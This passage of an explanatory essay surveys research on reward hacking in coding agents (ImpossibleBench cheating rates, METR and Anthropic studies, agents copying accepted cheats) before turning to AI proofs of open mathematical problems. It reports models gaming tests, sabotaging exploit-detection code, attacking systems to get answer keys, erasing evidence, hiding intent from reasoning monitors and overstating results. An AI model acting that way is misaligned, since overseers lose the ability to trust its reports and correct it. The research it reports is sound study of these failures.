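| When the behaviour goes wrong | During training | After the coin moves |
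| Reward when it goes wrong | High | Low |

Running right is a shortcut in the strict sense, like recognising cows by the grass, because it fails when the coin is moved, while going to the coin would still work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coin agent and a pneumonia classifier as famous examples of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

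Circling in the lagoon does not fit the definition, because the boat was not finishing races in training either. Anyone watching could see the fault without changing the conditions. Training on more varied races might not fix it, since circling would still be the best strategy wherever the targets allowed it.

The CoinRun comparison depends on knowing which goal the designers intended, and the reward does not always identify it. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects and seeking lines, so the choice shows the agent's inductive bias. It is a mistake only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines.

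### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents learn largely from tasks with automatic tests, which run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Tests are quick and objective, but they check only part of what a user wants. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Failing review does not by itself mean the agent cheated, because code can fail for being badly documented.

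METR reported in June 2025 that models had exploited flaws in its scoring in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. It thought this was probably because agents could read the scoring code in the research tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate comparison of five models, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited loopholes by far the most, often after being told not to.

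With ordinary tests, telling an exploit from a real solution takes careful reading. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by making the real solution fail. They altered the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written description. If a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test might require 5. In a stricter version, the tests required both 4 and 5. They told the agents to follow the description over the tests and not to work around the tests, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

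Cheating rates varied greatly with the type of problem. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from large software projects with a single altered value, but only 2.9% of the time on short self-contained problems with the same kind of alteration. The wording and the available options also mattered, as the next table shows for problems with contradictory tests.

| Problems and change | GPT-5 | o3 |
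|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loosely worded instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, told to stop and report faulty tests | 1% | 33% |
| Large projects, same strict approach | 54% | 49% |
| Large projects, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

The 92% probably overstates how often GPT-5 knowingly did something unwanted. The loosest instructions told it to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, and choosing to pass the tests is a defensible reading of those instructions. The 54% is harder to excuse, because the instructions said what to do about a faulty test. But those agents also had to keep submitting answers after each failure, and giving GPT-5 the option to hand over the task eliminated most of its cheating. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

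Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance on those tasks but stopped only some of the exploits. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and 42% to 65% on large projects.

### Rates in 2026

Newer models still cheat, though the rates depend heavily on the model and the test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% without the instruction to 31.6% with it.

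Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave short problems from *ImpossibleBench* to later models. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

In a different test, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in that family, cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard software. METR summarises ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the exploits.

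| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting every exploit as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task without one, and counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

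### From one exploit to general misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for using exploits. They first taught a model about possible exploits, then trained it on real coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. For example, it cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting exploits, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but not in agent tasks.

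One of the most effective remedies was to change a single line of the training instructions to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. According to the researchers, a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training it to exploit tests strengthens that conduct too, unless it has been told that the exploit is allowed.

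*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misbehaviour rose as models began to exploit rewards, but models whose training prompts presented this as acceptable misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to do it. The researchers also tried first training a model on documents that described exploiting rewards as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that belief much more often, even when somebody argued against it, but the belief did not prevent it from becoming misaligned. A model's stated beliefs about its conduct may therefore have less influence than the instructions it is given while learning the behaviour.

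The remedy may also leave some misbehaviour in place. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small open models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included a line encouraging it, and almost never after the researchers removed the line. The researchers took this as a sign that the habit was tied to the prompt and not deeply learned. But such a habit can return with a similar prompt, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

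### What the exploit generalises to

A later Anthropic experiment suggests that an exploit can generalise in more than one way. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the trained model attacked computer systems it had been told to leave alone, in order to get an answer key. The model from before this training never did so. But the trained model seemed well behaved when nothing was obviously grading it, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

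MacDiarmid's model had apparently learned something like "I am the kind of system that misbehaves", while the later model had learned something closer to "satisfy whatever grades the work". These descriptions are approximate, but they predict different behaviour when there is no grader.

The second rule, satisfying the grader, earns a high reward even on new tasks with new graders, so developers who measured only that reward would see excellent generalisation. Training might arrive at this rule because it is simpler on the message-length account, since it fits all 80 environments while the intended solution differs from one to the next.

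Reward exploits complicate the usual distinction between learning a general rule and learning a narrow one, because an exploit can be broad, flexible and robust to changes that would defeat a shortcut such as running right. The CoinRun agent also remained skilled at avoiding obstacles in new levels. Whether a system has generalised well therefore depends on which rule its designers wanted it to carry over, and a test can check that only in cases where the reward and the designers' goal differ.

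Ordinary tests rarely include such cases. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong with their model. Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of real security incidents that it had failed to catch misbehaviour of this severity in its checks before release. It also acknowledged that reward exploitation gets harder to reduce as models advance.

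### One accepted cheat

Exploits can also spread without any training. Vaid's agents each received a problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In some conditions, the agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

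When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may work as permission, or the cheat may simply show the agents how to pass. Several results support permission:

- In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.
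- Lone agents that read only one additional sentence, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents without that sentence or any earlier work to read cheated in four of 68.
- In a small open model, a probe trained to detect permission to cheat gave 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one, on a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this is the weakest of the three.

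But permission cannot fully explain the copying, since most agents still copied the cheat after the audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Those 59 had learned a way to pass a test that no honest method could pass.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The habit therefore came mostly from the conversation, as in in-context learning, and not from the weights, which never changed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, though all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next problem.

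A warning from an honest teammate worked best when it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which the older Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

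People respond to similar signals. In a 2008 experiment in the Dutch city of Groningen, Kees Keizer and colleagues hung flyers on bicycles parked by a wall with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped their flyer on the ground, and when it was covered in graffiti, 69% did. Like Vaid's agents, the cyclists at the graffiti-covered wall could see both the rule and that others had broken it. But they broke a different rule, by littering, so they were not just copying a method.

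### Children's loopholes and teachers' erasers

Young children use loopholes. When a parent who wants the games to stop tells a child to put the tablet down, the child may put it on the table and keep playing. In four studies with 723 participants, published in 2025, Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues found that this behaviour emerged at around five or six. Children aged four to ten expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than open disobedience, and they became better at inventing loopholes as they got older.

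Exploiting a loophole takes a child more understanding than obeying does. The child has to work out what the parent wants, find another meaning that the words allow, and judge that acting on it will be harder to punish than open disobedience. The boat agent did none of this, since it was trained only to raise a score and had no information about a race.

Adults also exploit the measures used to judge them. In a 2003 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results from Chicago's public schools for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious answer patterns, such as several pupils giving the same string of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators had cheated seriously, for instance by altering pupils' answers, in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating increased in low-scoring classes after the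 city began putting weak schools on probation and holding back pupils who failed.

Jacob and Levitt later helped the city retest some of the classes under close supervision. The scores of the suspected classes fell by more than a full grade level on average, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. The supervised test separated the score from what it was supposed to measure, as moving the coin did for the agent.

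The 4% to 5% figure for cheating by teachers is not comparable with the rates for coding agents, because teachers could raise scores honestly by teaching well and risked their jobs if they cheated. Agents in *ImpossibleBench* cannot succeed honestly and risk nothing by cheating.

### Knowing that a route is unwanted

The child with the tablet knows what the parent wants, so satisfying the wording while missing the point seems like cheating. The French pupils who worked out the captain's age did the same, but they apparently did not know that the adults wanted them to reject the question, so theirs seems like a misunderstanding. On this view, the CoinRun agent also misunderstood, since neither its behaviour nor its reward estimates gave any sign that the coin mattered to it.

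Coding agents are harder to classify, but there is evidence that they often know their exploits go against users' intentions. METR concluded in 2025 that models were aware of this and used the exploits anyway. When METR asked o3 after an exploit whether the user had wanted this, o3 answered no all ten times. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports a later METR case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased the evidence.

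None of this is conclusive. Answering a direct question correctly afterwards doesn't prove that a model was using the same knowledge during the task, just as Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had added differently. Hiding the evidence is more telling, because a model has no reason to hide something nobody would object to. But training can also produce concealment. Vaid cites an experiment in which a monitor's judgement of a model's written reasoning became part of the reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but left its intention out of the reasoning.

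A more practical way to tell misunderstanding from deliberate cheating is to give clearer instructions, which should correct a misunderstanding but may not stop deliberate cheating. By this test, most of GPT-5's cheating on short problems came from misunderstanding, or at least from indifference that one firm sentence could overcome, but much of its cheating on large projects did not. The accepted cheats in Vaid's teams fall in between, because the agents had read the rule but also had evidence that nobody enforced it.

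MacDiarmid's change of instructions is the best evidence that the distinction affects how models behave, and not only how people judge them. The model used the same exploits whether or not the instructions allowed them, but its later behaviour differed greatly between the two cases.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models show far fewer faults of this kind, METR may become more worried, since those models could have learned either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught.

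## Proofs of open mathematical problems

A coding agent can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, because the tests check only part of the work. This is much less likely with a mathematical proof, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An open problem also has no published solution, so a model cannot recall the answer as it might for a school exercise.

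On 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. OpenAI published ten more results in August. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000 in tokens. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that OpenAI had just solved a problem that he spent a couple of years on in graduate school and that led to some of his proudest work.

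On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. In the title, Aaronson mocks the view that language models only imitate text. Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P ≠ NP problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the two proofs establish bounds of different strengths.

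### Counting the solved problems

To measure this wave, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, AI alone or people with heavy AI assistance had resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year.

Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for the October release, 78 out of 372. Some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, because a single exception disproves a general claim and a system might come across one by trying many candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

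Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, which is not the same as its difficulty. A count of successes also leaves out the failures. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. No mathematician has a record like that across so many fields, but the model failed to solve most of the problems.

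### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which every object must get one colour from a fixed list. Each rule links two objects, and once one of them has a colour, the rule allows exactly one colour for the other. Suppose the colours are 0, 1 and 2, with 0 coming after 2, and the rules for three objects are:

- B's colour comes after A's.
- C's colour comes after B's.
- A's colour comes after C's.

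Giving A, B and C the colours 0, 1 and 2 satisfies all three rules. If the last rule instead required A and C to match, no colouring could satisfy more than two.

Checking whether a colouring can satisfy every rule is easy, even with millions of objects. The method is to try each colour for one object, since the rules then determine the colour of everything connected to it. This fails when even the best colouring violates a few rules, because nobody knows which rules to ignore, and following a wrong one makes every colour after it wrong.

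In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. He proposed that for any small fraction ε, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than ε of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody has found a fast method, and most experts believe none exists.

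The conjecture matters because it implies limits on approximation for a large family of problems. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate, a formal version that the checking program has accepted. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area usually translate a problem known to be hard into the new one. The translation writes each possible answer as a long string in a special code, so that a test can catch false answers by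 reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof replaces the two familiar codes with a completely new, recursive one, which she called "alien craziness". She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist.

She was much less impressed by the writing. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also found that it included irrelevant citations and didn't explain how it gets round known impossibility results. When she asked Astra to state the properties of one central component, it did so by combining claims from all over the paper.

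People in the field had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polyhedron is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, and it can have any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another, which is three for a cube. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is ever greater than n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube's diameter is exactly n − d, since 6 − 3 = 3.

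In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that exceeds the limit, but known examples exceeded it by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether the diameter always stays below some polynomial in n and d, such as n² × d. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that it does. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true.

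The answer matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The possible plans form a polyhedron, and the textbook version moves along its edges from corner to corner. If even the shortest path between two corners can be extremely long, no version that moves this way can always be fast.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The proof gives a family of polyhedra whose diameter eventually outgrows every polynomial. The result holds even if each step may jump to any other corner of the same face, as long as the dimension of the permitted faces grows slowly enough. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that he ran open online collaborations on this problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a question about overlapping sets,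 in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day.

Huiberts had not read the proof when she wrote about it, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate. She expects few practical consequences, because real software uses many tricks that take it off the polyhedron's edges. According to an AI model she asked, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Writing down that number would take ten billion billion digits, so nobody could find such a shape by trying polyhedra one at a time. The proof needed a general argument that such shapes exist.

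### From a correct proof to understanding

The case that these results show understanding has five steps:

1. The model could not recall a solution, because nobody had published one.
2. The solution is correct.
3. Trying steps at random could not have found it with the computation available.
4. The model must therefore have chosen promising steps, using an internal model of mathematics that works beyond its training examples.
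5. A system that can use such a model understands the domain, at least on Freeborn's definition.

The evidence for the second step is very strong for the 42% of October results that had a Lean certificate. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The formal statement can be far shorter than the proof, though. For one result about prime numbers, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, while the paper is 199 pages long. The proofs without certificates are less certain, and within four days of the release OpenAI had recorded three withdrawals and 14 repairs across the collection.

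The third step depends on how much computation the model used. Stewartson argues in *Mathocalypse* (2026) that companies have used "swarms" of thousands of chatbots to try endless combinations of existing ideas until one works. But OpenAI told reporters that almost all of the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens.

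Suppose a model has 20 million tokens, uses 100 on each step it tries, and has ten options at every point in the proof. It can then try 200,000 steps, which is enough to check every proof of five steps but not every proof of six, which would take over a million. The published proofs are far longer, so the model must have left nearly all of the possible paths untried. Some results took more computation, including the 199-page one, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. But even thousands of times more computation would extend a search that tries every option by only three or four steps.

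These figures all exclude training, when a model may have practised on an enormous number of proofs. It could have learned from them which steps are promising, but learning this is much of what people mean by becoming good at mathematics.

The fourth step has the least direct evidence. Researchers have traced the circuits behind modular addition, but nobody has done so for one of these proofs. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so for most results outsiders can see what the model proved but not how it found the proof.

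### Old methods in new combinations

In a weaker version of Stewartson's objection, the models choose their steps well but only recombine techniques that people invented. This describes some proofs better than others.

The objection fits the 199-page paper fairly well. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, and in October the model excluded them from a wide region on either side of it. Leech and colleagues rate the method's originality as low, since the paper includes a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result still surprised experts. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If Moshkovitz's first reading of the new code is right, the objection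 fits the Unique Games proof much less well.

Mathematicians also recombine existing methods, so if recombination ruled out understanding, it would rule it out for most of them too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. One of his own is to replace a curved space with a related object from another field. He found this trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he considers as far apart as problems can be, and he called both solutions "deeply creative". When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he also relied on a link that Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had already established between the theorem and a different field.

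People need far fewer examples to reach this point. A student who solved ten exercises a day, 250 days a year, for ten years would have solved 25,000. Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a single book that listed about 5,000 results, most of them with little or no proof. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, including a large part of the mathematics online.

Training on so much text gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and some of its successes may come from combining two fields that few people know together. The unit-distance result may be an example. The model used ideas from a distant field, and once mathematicians had seen the connection, they improved substantially on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. Breadth still doesn't explain how the model selected the method the problem needed from all those in its training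 data.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Mathematics is also unusually convenient for training because a developer can give a model millions of problems, let it attempt each one many times, and reward the attempts that a program confirms. An open problem is new, but the model has already had extensive training in writing proofs that pass a check. Moving from training problems to open ones is therefore a smaller change in kind than moving a pneumonia-detection network to another hospital, even though the open problems are much harder.

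OpenAI has not said enough about its training for anyone to measure how much this contributed. But one would expect complaints like Moshkovitz's about a model that learned this way, because a checker accepts a correct proof however badly it explains its ideas. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understood them. At the time of the release, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs, so mathematicians still lacked a large part of what they want from a proof.

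This objection doesn't show that the models lack an understanding of mathematics, since students also learn from exercises with known answers. But it does mean that the results are a poor guide to how well the same models would do where feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement.

### Inventing a training method

AI research is a useful comparison because developers know it well and are eager to automate it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training networks that matched a recent human-developed method. The models had not seen that method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

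By July, Sol could already solve open problems in mathematics, but this ability had not carried over very far. The invention task has a measurable score, but each measurement requires training a network, and a small gain may be due to chance. A proof checker, by contrast, gives a definite answer and takes little compute. The models also exaggerated in their reports, and no automatic check stopped them.

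Two newer models scored higher on the same test, though neither fully solved the task. Both already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises most tests of research ability for using narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents two research questions from work that researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

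Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and the models that produced the October and November proofs might have done better. Epoch AI's task also has no human score. The method's inventors succeeded by definition, but nobody knows how many other researchers would have come up with anything as good with the same budget.
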